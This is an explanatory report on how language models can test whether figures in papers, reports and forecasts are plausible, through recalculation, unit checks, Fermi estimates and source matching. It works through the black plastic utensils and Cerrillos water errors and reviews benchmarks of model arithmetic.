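# Using language models to check whether numbers are plausible, in oversight and forecasting

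## What a numerical sanity check is and what it can catch

A numerical sanity check is a quick test of whether a figure could be right, without establishing its exact value. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can run these tests on figures in a scientific paper, a government report, a forecast or another model's analysis. In this report, the writer is the model or person that produced a figure, and the checker is the model that tests it. An arithmetic error in a 2024 paper on black plastic kitchen utensils is a useful first example because readers could find it using only the paper.

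### The black plastic utensils error

Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2024), in *From e-waste to living space*, screened 203 black plastic household products sold in the United States and found flame retardants in some of them, which they attributed to recycled electronics. They estimated that a person cooking with contaminated utensils would take in 34,700 nanograms (billionths of a gram) a day of one of these chemicals, BDE-209, which was once common in the casings of electronic goods. They compared this with the US Environmental Protection Agency's reference dose, a daily intake unlikely to do any harm, which is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. For a 60 kg adult, they calculated the reference dose as 42,000 nanograms a day and wrote that the exposure would approach the limit. The exposure was 83% of that figure. But 7,000 times 60 is 420,000, so the exposure was only 8% of the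 correct reference dose.

Newspapers told readers to throw out their spatulas. Joe Schwarcz, a chemist who directs McGill University's Office for Science and Society, redid the multiplication and explained the mistake in the office's *Are Black Plastic Spatulas and Serving Spoons Safe to Use?* Others noticed it too, according to WHYY's *How does electronic waste end up in black plastic kitchen utensils?* In *Study correction does not impact conclusion* (2025), Toxic-Free Future, the advocacy group behind the study, thanks unnamed scientists for pointing it out. The researchers sent the journal a correction on 26 November 2024, and the journal published it on 15 December. In this first *Corrigendum to 'From e-waste to living space'* (2024), they give 420,000 as the correct value, describe the exposure as an order of magnitude below the reference dose, and state that the paper's overall conclusion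 stands.

The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *How a simple math error sparked a panic about black plastic kitchen utensils* (2024), can see how peer reviewers lost track of the zeros. He suspects that the researchers didn't recheck the wrong number because it suited their story so well. The choice of unit made the arithmetic harder to follow. Schwarcz pointed out that micrograms would have worked just as well, and in micrograms the calculation is 7 times 60, with the result compared to an exposure of 34.7. Gelman also disputes that a factor of ten leaves the recommendations unchanged. He argues that if the researchers had published 8% and then found that the true figure was 80%, they would have called it a big deal, so an error in the other direction should matter as much. Even if a cook might still throw the spatula away, a regulator needs to know the size of the risk to decide what to deal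 with first.

### Four ways to test a figure

Redoing the arithmetic is the easiest test, and here multiplying 7,000 by 60 was enough to expose the wrong limit. But the test covers only the steps that the checker repeats, and that multiplication would not have caught a second error, in the exposure estimate. A second *Corrigendum to ‘From e-waste to living space’* (2025), published in July, reports that the researchers had also misread the formula behind the exposure figure of 34,700. The corrected exposure is 0.27 × 250,000 × 0.117, or about 7,900 nanograms a day, which is 2% of the limit.

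A checker can also use dimensional analysis, which means checking that both sides of a calculation measure the same kind of thing, such as energy or money per person. An exposure of 34,700 nanograms per day can't sensibly be divided by a dose of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram per day until the calculation includes a body weight. In the corrected formula, the 250,000 is in nanograms per gram of plastic and the 0.117 is a proportion with no units, so the 0.27 must be in grams per day for the answer to be in nanograms per day. Dimensional analysis can't catch the original error, because 42,000 nanograms per day has the same units as 420,000.

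A dimensional check can also miss an error in the units. The journalist Karen Hao wrote in *Empire of AI* that a data centre Google had proposed in Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the town's roughly 88,000 residents. The figure for the town's consumption came from a government document, which Hao (2025) has since explained gave the units as litres when they were cubic metres, which are a thousand times larger. Both are units of volume, so the calculation was dimensionally sound.

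An independent estimate of the quantity exposed this error. Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, divided the book's 5,097,946 litres a year by the number of residents and the days in a year, and got 0.2 litres per person per day. An adult has to drink ten times that to stay alive, and the average Chilean buys about 180 litres of mains water a day. At that rate, 88,000 people would buy 88,000 × 180 × 365 = 5.8 billion litres a year, compared with 5.1 million in the book.

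A calculation of that sort is a Fermi estimate, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi. It splits a quantity into factors that are easier to guess, then multiplies them to get a rough answer. Plus' *The art of guessing* (2014) works through the stock example, the number of piano tuners in Chicago. If 2.7 million people live in families of four, one family in twenty has a piano, each piano is tuned once a year and each tuner does 1,000 tunings a year, Chicago has about 34 piano tuners.

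The remaining test compares a figure with others that must agree with it. The paper's abstract reports flame retardants in 85% of "analyzed products". NDTV's *Is your favorite black kitchenware safe?* applied that percentage to all 203 products, which would mean about 173 were contaminated, but Toxic-Free Future's own summary reports only 17. *A Failed Quest*, by the industrial chemist Mark Jones, explains that the researchers analysed in detail only the 20 products with the most bromine, so the 17 contaminated products are 85% of those 20 and about 8% of all 203.

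The same kind of test works on the exposure. Dividing 34,700 by 0.27 and 0.117 gives the concentration that must have gone into the formula, about 1,100 milligrams per kilogram of plastic, but the four utensils in the second correction have a median of 250. Jones finds that the mean of all 20 items, including toys and hair accessories, is 1,095, which does fit, and argues that the researchers reported this mean as the median for utensils. They maintain that it was the median for the kitchen items. Whoever is right, a checker who had the concentrations could have found the mismatch.

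### Measuring errors and confidence

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and two figures differ by k orders of magnitude if one is 10^k times the other. The wrong limit for utensils was one order of magnitude too low, and the wrong water figure for Cerrillos was three orders too low. Log error measures this difference on a continuous scale, as the base-10 logarithm of the estimate divided by the true value. A log error of 1 means the estimate is ten times too high, and −1 means it is ten times too low. Plus recounts that Fermi dropped strips of paper into the blast of the first atomic bomb test and estimated its yield at 10,000 tons of TNT. Instruments measured 20,000, so his log error was −0.3. The figure of 34,700 nanograms, compared with the corrected 7,900, has a log error of 0.64.

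A Fermi estimate is meant to be accurate to within about one order of magnitude, so it won't expose a much smaller error. Masley made such an error in his own post when calculating how much the data centre would actually use. He converted 3.8 million litres a day to 1,767 million a year, but the correct figure is 1,387 million. That is an error of 0.1 orders of magnitude, which a rough estimate would miss but a calculator would catch immediately.

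A checker can show how rough an estimate is by giving an interval, which is a lower and an upper bound that contain the true value with a stated probability. For example, a checker might give 10 to 100 as its 90% interval for the number of piano tuners in Chicago. Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. If a checker gives fifty 90% intervals and 35 of them contain the true value, coverage is 70% and the intervals are too narrow. An interval score combines width and misses into one penalty. Calibration is how closely a checker's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a well-calibrated checker labels 100 figures as wrong with 80% confidence, about 80 of them are wrong.

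A checker's precision is the share of the items it flags that are real errors, and its recall is the share of real errors that it flags. If a document contains ten errors and the checker flags twelve items, six of which are real errors, its precision is 50% and its recall is 60%. Measuring recall requires knowing how many errors the document contains. Nobody knows this for an ordinary document, so researchers often seed a text with errors and count how many the checker finds.

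### Plausible figures and true ones

A sanity check differs from looking a figure up in its source, and either can succeed where the other fails. In the Cerrillos case, the source contained the mistake, so looking the figure up would have confirmed the wrong number. Hao accepts the criticism that sense-checking the document's numbers would have avoided the mistake.

Another passage in the same book contains the opposite kind of error. It stated that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. In the study it draws on, that amount (4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres) is withdrawal, which is all the water taken from a source, most of which is returned. Consumption, the part that evaporates, is 0.38 to 0.60 billion cubic metres, about one-eleventh as much. Few readers know enough about global water use to notice that the larger number is wrong, but, as Masley notes,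 the correct one is in the study's next sentence. Hao has corrected this passage as well.

So a figure can pass every quick test and still be false. The exposure estimate of 34,700 nanograms passed for months. Scientific American's *Flame Retardants in Black Plastic Spatulas Concern Scientists*, which covered the first correction, reported that the estimate was still correct.

A figure can also look absurd and be correct. With the right unit, the residents of Cerrillos used 5,097,946,720 litres in 2019, or about 159 litres each per day, which is ordinary. Google's filing allowed for 169 litres a second, or 5,329,584,000 a year. That is 1.045 times the residents' use, so one building could have drawn more water than the town's whole population. This follows directly from the two figures, though it sounds like another error. Molly Taft, in a WIRED article that Undark (2025) republished, calls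 such a request "still nothing to sneeze at".

The 169 litres is a maximum, and Masley expects actual use to be far lower because another Google data centre with the same permitted amount drew only a fifth of it. Hao declines to lower the figure, arguing that any particular reduction would be speculation. A sanity check cannot settle this disagreement because both figures are possible.

The table sets the four tests, and the source lookup, against five common kinds of error.

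| Error | Redo the arithmetic | Check the units | Estimate independently | Compare with related figures | Look up the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slipped decimal (42,000 for 420,000) | Yes, if the inputs are there | No | Usually, if the estimate is good to well within a factor of ten | Yes, if another figure depends on it | No, if the slip is the writer's own; the source has the correct 7,000 |
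| Wrong unit (litres for cubic metres) | No | Only if the units measure different things or a conversion is visible | Yes, for a factor of 1,000 | Yes, for example use per person | No, if the source has the same error |
| Wrong population (85% of 203 products instead of 20) | No; 17 out of 20 is 85% | No | Rarely | Yes, if the counts are there | Yes |
| Invented but plausible figure | No | No | No | Only if it clashes with another figure | Yes; the figure is not there |
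| False citation for a correct figure | No | No | No | No | Yes |

The lower rows matter a good deal for text that language models write, because a model can produce a number of the right size, in the right units, and cite a source that does not contain it. Quick tests miss most such numbers. A report of "no problems found" is therefore weak evidence that the figures are real, and a reader who takes it as proof risks overreliance, which means accepting a model's output when it is wrong.

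People who oversee AI output or work from forecasts want the quick tests anyway, because they receive more figures than they can trace. Suppose an analysis contains 300 numbers and tracing one to its source takes ten minutes. That is 50 hours of work on a document that a model may have written in a few minutes, and the reviewer will probably have another one the next day. A sanity check can tell the reviewer which dozen figures to trace first. For a forecast the case is stronger still, since a figure for 2030 has no source that could confirm it, and until then a reader can only test its inputs, its arithmetic and its plausibility. Scientific reviewing has the same shortage of time: *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) proposes that models look for critical errors in manuscripts so that human reviewers can spend their hours on questions such as novelty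 and significance. That proposal took its inspiration from the Black Spatula Project, a volunteer effort named after the utensils paper, which had run language models over about 500 papers by the time of heise online's *No more calculation errors?*

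## Redoing the arithmetic and checking the units

Suppose a report says that a 100 MW (megawatt) data centre runs at full power all year and uses 876 MWh (megawatt-hours) of electricity in that time. The figure is too small by a factor of 1,000, although the unit is right and the number looks precise. A checker can find the error from the report alone by multiplying 100 MW by the 8,760 hours in a year, which gives 876,000 MWh.

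### The steps, worked on a data centre

The checker first restates the figure with its unit, population and period, as in "876 megawatt-hours of electricity used by the whole site in one year." This often shows that information is missing before any calculation starts. In another report, "100 MW" might mean the size of the grid connection, the average draw, or the draw of the computers without their cooling, and these lead to different annual totals. Restating the figure would also have kept a news site from misreading the black plastic study, where it applied a share calculated from 20 products to all 203.

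Next the checker rebuilds the calculation from the inputs. Energy is power multiplied by time, and a year has 365 × 24 = 8,760 hours, so the site uses 100 × 8,760 = 876,000 MWh. A language model should do this by running code, and should keep the code so that a person can rerun it:

```
power_mw = 100
hours = 365 * 24
energy_mwh = power_mw * hours    # 876000
ratio = 876 / energy_mwh         # 0.001
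```

Running the calculation backwards also helps. Dividing 876 MWh by 100 MW gives 8.76 hours, so the reported amount would power the site for a little longer than a working day.

If the report splits the total between servers, cooling and everything else, the parts have to add up to the whole. Three percentages rounded to whole numbers can add up to 99 or 101, but a sum of 104 means at least one is wrong. The checker should also recalculate any percentage change from the two figures behind it, since writers often confuse percentages with percentage points. A rise from 4% to 5% is an increase of one percentage point, or 25%.

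Then the checker cancels the units. Megawatts times hours gives megawatt-hours, a unit of energy, so the units are correct. They are correct whether the answer is 876 or 876,000, so this check can't catch the arithmetic error. It would catch an annual use given as 876,000 MW, since a megawatt measures power, not energy. A checker needs both tests because recalculation alone can miss unit errors. A program multiplies 100 by 8,760 whatever the numbers stand for. If the 100 were megawatt-hours per day, multiplying it by the hours in a year would give a meaningless result, and only the unit check would show it.

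The last step is to look at the ratio of the reported figure to the recalculated one, which here is 0.001, a log error of −3. An exact power of ten usually means a slipped decimal point or a wrong metric prefix. Here, 876,000 MWh is 876 GWh (gigawatt-hours), so the writer probably had the right number but the wrong unit. A ratio of exactly 12 suggests a monthly figure in place of an annual one, and 3.6 suggests a mix-up of kilowatt-hours and megajoules. A ratio of 0.7 more likely reflects a different assumption, such as the site drawing 70% of its maximum on average, and the checker should ask about it before calling the figure wrong.

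### How well models calculate

A language model without a calculator produces the digits of an answer the same way it produces words, and it makes mistakes that a calculator would not. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to add pairs of random numbers and write only the answer, with 100 pairs at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers grew longer, and most of the models were making some mistakes by 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code. Its remaining errors came from not running code or from miscopying the result, which is a good reason to show the reviewer the program's output as well as the model's account of it.

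Most of the mistakes were of two kinds. In the first, a model carries a one when it shouldn't, or fails to carry it when it should, and a single digit comes out wrong by one. In the second, it misaligns the numbers, and the error is much larger. The correct sum of 555,555 and 123,456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006, about eight times as much. A rough estimate would catch the second kind of mistake but almost never the first. Few figures in a report have 20 digits, so the kinds of mistake matter more here than the error rates.

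Multiplication matters more for checking, and small models are bad at it. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five models on 16,991 multiplications, from one digit by one digit up to three digits by four. The models had roughly 1 to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a rough measure of its size). Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. Errors that small would pass a plausibility test. They also make the model unreliable for checking someone else's multiplication, because a 1% discrepancy could be the writer's error or the model's.

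Larger models can multiply accurately if they first write out enough working, which is usually called reasoning. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) tested eight leading models of 2025 on numbers with up to 15 significant digits and told them not to use calculators. Nearly all the models sorted numbers and found the largest without error, and they added well. They did poorly on multiplication, division, powers and standard deviations unless they reasoned at length, which took between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens (word fragments) for a single calculation. The scoring was strict because it counted only the digits a model got right before its first mistake, as a share of 15. A score of 20% therefore means that the first three digits were correct, which is too few for accounting but enough for a sanity check. Code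 is still better because it gives all the digits and uses a fraction of the tokens.

Everyday problems are harder in that a model has to choose the formula as well as apply it. For *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues wrote 500 questions of the kind people put to online calculators, in areas such as finance, health, physics and statistics. Four of the seven researchers work for Omni Calculator, and the company's calculators supplied the reference answers. In October 2025 the team put each question to five chatbots through their ordinary web pages. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 63% right, Grok 4 62.8%, DeepSeek V3.2 52%, the free version of ChatGPT-5 49.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45.2%. No model got more than 44% of the physics questions right.

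These scores come from a test stricter than a sanity check, because an answer counted only if, after rounding, it matched the calculator's display exactly. One question asked for the value of $50,000 after 18 months at 5% interest, compounded weekly. The correct answer is $53,892.27, and DeepSeek's answer of $53,890.45 scored zero because it was $1.82 too low. Rounding and precision slips of this kind made up 34.7% of all errors. On average, the five models got 45.5% of the questions wrong, or about 30% if those slips are forgiven.

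Some of the remaining errors were serious. Calculation mistakes made up 33.4% of the errors, and wrong formulas, assumptions or inputs another 30%. In a question about seven LEDs wired in parallel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the whole circuit's current to each LED and got 294 milliwatts instead of 42. Code would prevent most of the rounding and calculation errors, but not wrong formulas or misread inputs, which affected about one answer in seven. The models also tended to fail on the same questions, with correlations between any two models' results ranging from 0.38 to 0.65.

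The answer key also has problems. The paper's appendix contains seven sample errors, and one concerns a 35-year-old who has $40,000, saves $500 a month and earns 7% a year until the age of 67. The key gives $1,009,919.76, and Grok 4 answered $1,056,211.38. Herambourg and colleagues attribute the difference to an error in Grok's value for 40,000 × 1.07³², but that error changes the total by only $48, and the two answers are $46,292 apart. The key's total is based on a single $6,000 deposit at the end of each year. Redoing the calculation with the deposit at the start of each year gives Grok's answer to the cent. The question doesn't specify the timing, and deposits at the end of every month would give about $1,031,000, which matches neither answer.

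Another sample question asks for the "stress concentration factor" of a composite material, given only its stiffness. ChatGPT-5 replied that the information was insufficient and lost the point. The reply was reasonable, because the factor describes how much a hole or notch raises the stress around it, and the question mentions neither. Two doubtful cases out of seven are too few to estimate how many of the 500 are doubtful, but they suggest that the true scores were somewhat higher and that a disagreement between a checker and a reference answer needs review before anyone calls it an error. The models are also more than a year old, and the newest ones may score very differently.

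A correct final number doesn't prove that the formula was right, either. Two mistakes can cancel, or a model can remember the answer. *TPS-CalcBench* (Zheng, Qiao and Huang, 2026) contains 420 problems about the heating of hypersonic vehicles and scores the answer and the method separately. The researchers checked the units of each answer, and a second model graded eight aspects of the solution, including the choice of formula, the consistency of the units and the plausibility of the result. Across 13 models, they found systematic weaknesses in how the models chose formulas, which a check of the final answers alone would have missed. This is a reason for a checker working on a report to write down the formula and its source before calculating anything. A misread formula caused the second error in the black plastic study.

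### Units and notation

When large models write out a full solution, they seldom get the units wrong. Herambourg and colleagues recorded unit errors as 0.0% of the total. *CMPhysBench* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 520 problems in condensed matter physics, mostly at graduate level, and even the best model got fewer than 30% right. Yet unit errors made up less than 2% of the mistakes, while misused concepts made up between under 35% (o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 66.5% (GPT-4o). These shares are approximate because the researchers had GPT-4o sort the mistakes. Still, dimensional analysis will probably catch few mistakes in a strong model's written-out calculations. It should catch more in figures that people have copied between documents, and in answers that a model gives without showing its working.

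*Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) shows how badly that can go. The study rewrites 3,600 word problems with exact answers in equivalent forms, writing 0.5 as 1/2, 8,230 as 8.23 × 10³, or 2 metres as 200 centimetres. The question still asks for the answer in the original unit. Atta-Duncan tested compressed versions of four models that anyone can download (Qwen3.5 in two sizes, GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral Small 4). They answered between 96.9% and 99.6% of the problems correctly in the original wording.

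On 1,000 problems with converted units, the Qwen models got at least 99.7% right and GPT-OSS-20B got 97.1%. Mistral Small 4 got 69.9%, compared with 98% for the same problems in their original units. Of its 301 wrong answers, 265 were out by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000. One problem asks for the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. Mistral correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres, but gave the answer as 3,630 metres instead of 36.3. Dimensional analysis doesn't catch this error, because the answer is still a length, but dividing it by the correct answer gives exactly 100.

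Nearly all of the power-of-ten errors came from two of the four problem types, repeated lengths and fractions of a container's capacity. Atta-Duncan had switched reasoning off for Mistral and Qwen, but the Qwen models still typically wrote 170 to 200 tokens on these problems, while Mistral's median reply was 11 tokens, barely more than the answer itself. That fits the idea that writing out the conversion prevents the mistake, though the study did not test this directly.

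In the same study, the program that read the models' answers did not recognise numbers written in the form 1.494 × 10⁴, so it accepted between 0.5% and 34.7% of the answers to problems in scientific notation. After Atta-Duncan fixed the formatting, between 88.6% and 99.6% were correct. An automatic checker with the same fault would raise hundreds of false alarms by marking correct arithmetic as wrong.

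The other result concerns a shortcut, which is to ask a model the same question in several equivalent forms and flag the figure if the answers differ. Atta-Duncan tried this with three forms of each of 120 problems and found 122 disagreements, 121 of which were false alarms. Three ordinary rewordings of the same problems, with the numbers unchanged, produced only 15. The test shows that a change in notation can make a model's answers disagree even when its original answer was right. It can't show how the method would do on harder problems, because the models almost never got these wrong in the first place.

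Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, looked at what happens inside a model when units differ. They asked questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The correct answer depends on a single quantity, which they call the margin:

margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two numbers, and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the first bracket is 1.96 because 110 is much larger than 1.2. The second is −2 because a centimetre is a hundredth of a metre. The margin is about −0.04, and the minus sign means 1.2 m is larger.

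If a model converted both lengths to the same unit before comparing them, its preference should follow the margin. Sasaki and colleagues found that it instead follows rough cues from the two brackets separately, namely which number is bigger and which unit is bigger. They tested this most fully on Qwen3-4B-Base with metric lengths. Among pairs with a margin between −0.2 and 0.2, the margin explained only 2% of the variation in the model's preferences, while the signs of the two brackets explained 76%. When they altered the parts of the model's internal activity that corresponded to each bracket, its answers shifted in the predicted direction more reliably than when they altered the parts matching other explanations.

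A margin of 0.2 means that one quantity is about 1.6 times the other. Accuracy was high when the quantities were much further apart than that, so this weakness should rarely make the checker miss a thousandfold error like the one in the data centre report. It is more dangerous when a figure is close to a legal limit that uses a different unit, because the cues then conflict and the checker has to determine which side of the limit the figure is on.

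Notation causes similar trouble even without units. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580. Seven models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered such questions correctly only 50% to 70% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Two of them nearly always chose whichever number came second. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal activity gave the right answer more than 93% of the time for every model. The researchers could also recover the size of a number from one of these models with a typical error of 2.3% in artificial examples and 19% in scientific papers.

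So the models had the information but failed to use it when they answered. Further training on this task raised average accuracy from 57% to 92%, and to 95% when the training also rewarded the model for making the comparison easy to read from its internal activity. A much simpler remedy for a checker is a few lines of code that convert every figure to one unit and one notation before the model judges anything. The models made no mistakes when both numbers were in the same notation, so this would remove the problem.

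It is hard to say how much of this applies to current checkers. Sasaki and colleagues used models with 4 to 32 billion parameters that answered immediately. The only large models Yuchi and colleagues tested were GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, which scored 94% and 92%. Neither reasons before answering. Mistral Small 4 has 119 billion parameters but uses only 6.5 billion of them at a time. None of the three studies tested a leading model that reasons at length, which would probably convert the units first and get most of these questions right. The results are a better guide to cheap checkers, such as a small model that an organisation runs over thousands of figures with reasoning switched off.

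### When the working already contains a slip

A checker often sees the writer's working as well as the final figure, and may copy a mistake from it. Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) tested this in *Fragile Thoughts* by giving 13 models the first steps of solutions to school maths problems and asking them to finish. They planted a false equation, such as 9 × 4 = 15, in one set of 100 problems, and a correct conversion into an unexpected unit in another set of 100. In a problem about how many hours a man jogs in two weeks, the planted step gives his time as 14,400 seconds instead of the original solution's 240 minutes. The table gives the share of correct final answers without and with the planted step, for six of the models and for the average of all 13.

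| Model | False equation: without / with | Unexpected unit: without / with |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% / 22% | 83% / 50% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% / 39% | 85% / 74% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% / 73% | 97% / 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98% / 92% | 96% / 90% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% / 92% | 99% / 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% / 99% | 100% / 98% |
| Average of 13 models | 96% / 78% | 95% / 86% |

The small models mostly built on the false equation, as when GPT-4o mini based the rest of its answer on 42 + 14 = 54. Gemini 3 Flash labeled a similar error a typo and recalculated. Larger models had less of an advantage with the unexpected units, and GPT-5.2's accuracy fell about as much with them as with the false equations. But a change of a few points on 100 problems could be chance, and Aravindan and Kejriwal mark the drop from unexpected units as statistically significant for only two models, Ministral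 3B and GPT-4o mini. They also warn that many of the questions don't state a unit for the answer. If a question asks only "How long will it take?", an answer in seconds is correct, but the scoring may count it as wrong.

Even with those doubts, an easy precaution is to give the checker only the question and the inputs at first, and have it produce its own figure. It can then see the writer's steps to find where the two calculations diverge.

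### Matching a figure to its source

None of these tests can catch an invented but plausible input, such as a 6.1% growth rate for some country. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) proposes a mechanical test for such inputs. Solatorio works at the World Bank, and the design suits a chatbot that answers questions from a statistical database.

The database returns each figure as a record with an identifier, the indicator, the country, the year, the value and the unit. When the model uses a figure from a record, it must wrap the number in a tag containing the identifier. An ordinary program outside the model then looks up the record and compares the number with the recorded value under a rule chosen in advance. The rule can require an exact match, allow rounding to a set number of decimals, accept other scales such as "K" for thousands, or allow a small difference if the text includes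 a word like "about". If the values match, the program displays the number with a "verified" mark. If they don't, it displays a warning. Untagged numbers get no mark. Because the program adds the marks when it displays the text, the model can't make a number look verified by typing a tick next to it.

In Solatorio's demonstration, a user asks how much the Philippine economy grew in 2024. The model answers 5.69%, while the World Bank's record has 5.69201612823412%, so the program displays a warning under the exact-match rule. The same answer would pass under a rule that allows rounding to two decimals, and 6% would pass under one that allows rounding to whole numbers. What "verified" means therefore depends on the rule, and Solatorio suggests that data publishers also publish the rule that suits their data, such as exact equality for a drug dose.

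This check and a plausibility test each catch errors the other misses. An invented 6.1% can't get the mark, because it matches no record. But Solatorio states explicitly that the mark guarantees only that a figure matches its source, not that the source is correct. The wrong water figure for Cerrillos would have passed, because it matched the government document.

The scheme has other gaps. The program compares only the values, so if a model put the Philippine figure in a sentence about Vietnam, the number would keep its mark, and a reader would have to open the source details to notice. As Solatorio writes the rule for scales, a number passes if multiplying it by an accepted scale, such as 1,000, gives the stored value, even if the text doesn't say "thousand", so 876 MWh would match a record of 876,000 MWh. The program also can check only the numbers that the model tags. Solatorio reports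 that models tagged numbers "with reasonable recall" in early experiments, but adds that this needs further study.

Proof-Carrying Numbers does not yet cover figures that a writer has calculated from others, such as totals and ratios. In the data centre report, the program could verify the 100 MW against a record of the site's capacity, but without a record of annual use it would leave the 876 MWh unmarked. Solatorio proposes having the program recompute such figures from verified inputs. For now, a reviewer has to match the inputs to their sources and redo the multiplication separately.

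## Making an independent rough estimate

Redoing the arithmetic works only when a report gives its inputs, and it doesn't catch errors in those inputs. A checker can avoid both problems by estimating the quantity from background knowledge or from sources it looks up. It should do this before seeing the claimed figure, so that the figure can't influence the estimate.

### The steps, worked on a canyon full of concrete

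A benchmark (a standard set of test questions) published by Sentinel (2026) includes the question of what fraction of the Grand Canyon a year's worth of the world's concrete would fill. The benchmark had 29 questions in May 2026. Its publisher is probably the Sentinel that monitors global risks with the help of skilled forecasters.

The checker first defines the quantity, which here is the volume of concrete the world produces in a year divided by the volume of the canyon. A figure in tonnes therefore has to be converted to a volume using concrete's density. The definition also has to distinguish concrete from cement, the powder that binds the sand and gravel together, because cement makes up only about a seventh of concrete's weight.

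Next, the checker splits the quantity into factors that are easier to find or guess, and gives each one a range. Sentinel's reference solution has three factors. World cement output is 4.0 to 4.2 billion tonnes a year, according to the US Geological Survey. A cubic metre of concrete contains 300 to 400 kg of cement, according to industry standards. The National Park Service puts the canyon's volume at 4.17 trillion cubic metres, which Sentinel treats as exact. The solution also includes a reliability grade for each source, which helps a reviewer decide which factor to question first.

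The checker then combines the middle values. For a range, it should use the geometric midpoint, which is the square root of the product of its two ends. For 300 to 400, this is about 346, close to the ordinary average of 350. The choice matters much more for a range of 10 to 1,000, where the geometric midpoint is 100 and the ordinary average is 505.

```
cement_kg = 4.1e12
cement_per_m3 = (300 * 400) ** 0.5                   # 346
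canyon_m3 = 4.17e12
fraction = cement_kg / cement_per_m3 / canyon_m3     # 0.0028
```

So a year's concrete would fill about 0.28% of the canyon. The solution assumes that all cement goes into concrete, but some goes into mortar, so the true fraction is slightly smaller.

Last, the checker repeats the estimate by a second route. *Cement and concrete around the world*, from the cement industry's global association (GCCA), gives a figure for concrete itself, 14.0 billion cubic metres in 2020. Dividing that by the canyon's volume gives 0.0034, about 20% more than the first answer. The agreement is encouraging, but the two routes aren't fully independent. Both use the same canyon volume. The association also gives cement output as 4.2 billion tonnes, which is exactly 300 kg per cubic metre of concrete, and such a round ratio suggests that someone calculated the concrete figure from the cement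 figure.

There are usually several routes to an estimate. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) includes prompts for six. A model can work down from a national or global total, or up from a single person or object. It can multiply a rate by a length of time, or calculate a volume from lengths and densities. It can also adjust a similar quantity it knows well by a ratio, or set a lower and an upper bound and take their geometric mean. For the canyon, multiplying length by width by depth would test the one number that both routes above rely on.

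### How the errors combine

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so the log errors of the factors add up too. (When the estimate divides by a factor, that factor's error counts with the opposite sign.) If the errors are independent and as likely to be too high as too low, some of them cancel. For n factors with errors of typical size s, meaning a standard deviation of s, the error of the product has a typical size of:

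s × √n

Suppose an estimate multiplies four factors, each off by a factor of 1.6 (0.2 on a log10 scale). If the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of 2.5 (0.2 × √4 = 0.4). If all four errors are in the same direction, it is off by a factor of 6.3 (0.2 × 4 = 0.8).

Splitting a quantity into four factors with independent errors beats guessing it directly only if the typical error of each factor is less than half that of the direct guess. If the errors instead all go in the same direction, each factor's typical error must be less than a quarter of the direct guess's. Splitting therefore makes the estimate worse when the checker knows the factors no better than the total.

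When some factors are more uncertain than others, their combined error is the square root of the sum of their squared errors. Three factors off by 0.1 and one off by 0.8 give a combined error of about 0.82, and making the three good factors exact would only reduce it to 0.8. A checker with time to look up one number should therefore look up the most uncertain one.

### A sound method with one wrong input

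One of the language models that Sentinel tested estimated the fraction at about 0.0005, which is too low by a factor of six (a log error of −0.77).

Most of the model's work was good. It assumed the canyon was about 450 km long, 15 km wide and 1.5 km deep, then took 30% to 50% of the volume of a box that size to allow for the sloping sides. The ranges in its program give a volume of roughly 3,760 cubic kilometres, within 10% of the official figure. It used the right density to convert tonnes of concrete to cubic metres, and the units cancel.

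The mistake was in the amount of concrete. The model recalled estimates of "4-5 billion tonnes per year", but the reference solution implies about 28 billion tonnes and the industry association's figure implies about 34 billion. World cement output is 4.2 billion tonnes, so the model probably used the cement figure for concrete. Changing only this input to 28 billion tonnes gives 0.0031, which is close to the results of both reference routes.

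The model checked the number by estimating that China might produce 2 to 3 billion tonnes and the rest of the world another 2 to 3 billion, and it treated the total as support. But these estimates look like the same remembered cement figure split in half, so their sum would match that figure whether or not it was right for concrete. Calculating how much cement the concrete would need would have exposed the error, because 4.5 billion tonnes of concrete contain only about 0.65 billion tonnes of cement, less than a sixth of what the world makes.

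The model's 90% interval also missed the reference answer. In its reasoning, the model widened the range for concrete to 2 to 8 billion tonnes to be more generous, but it then wrote 2.5 to 7 billion in the program. Together with the other factors, this gives an interval of about 0.00024 to 0.0009, and the reference answer is three times the upper end. The range for concrete allowed for uncertainty about the figure, but not for the possibility that the figure measured something else. Models often give intervals that are too narrow. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) found that models' 99% intervals contained the true answer only about 65% of the time.

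### How accurate the estimates are

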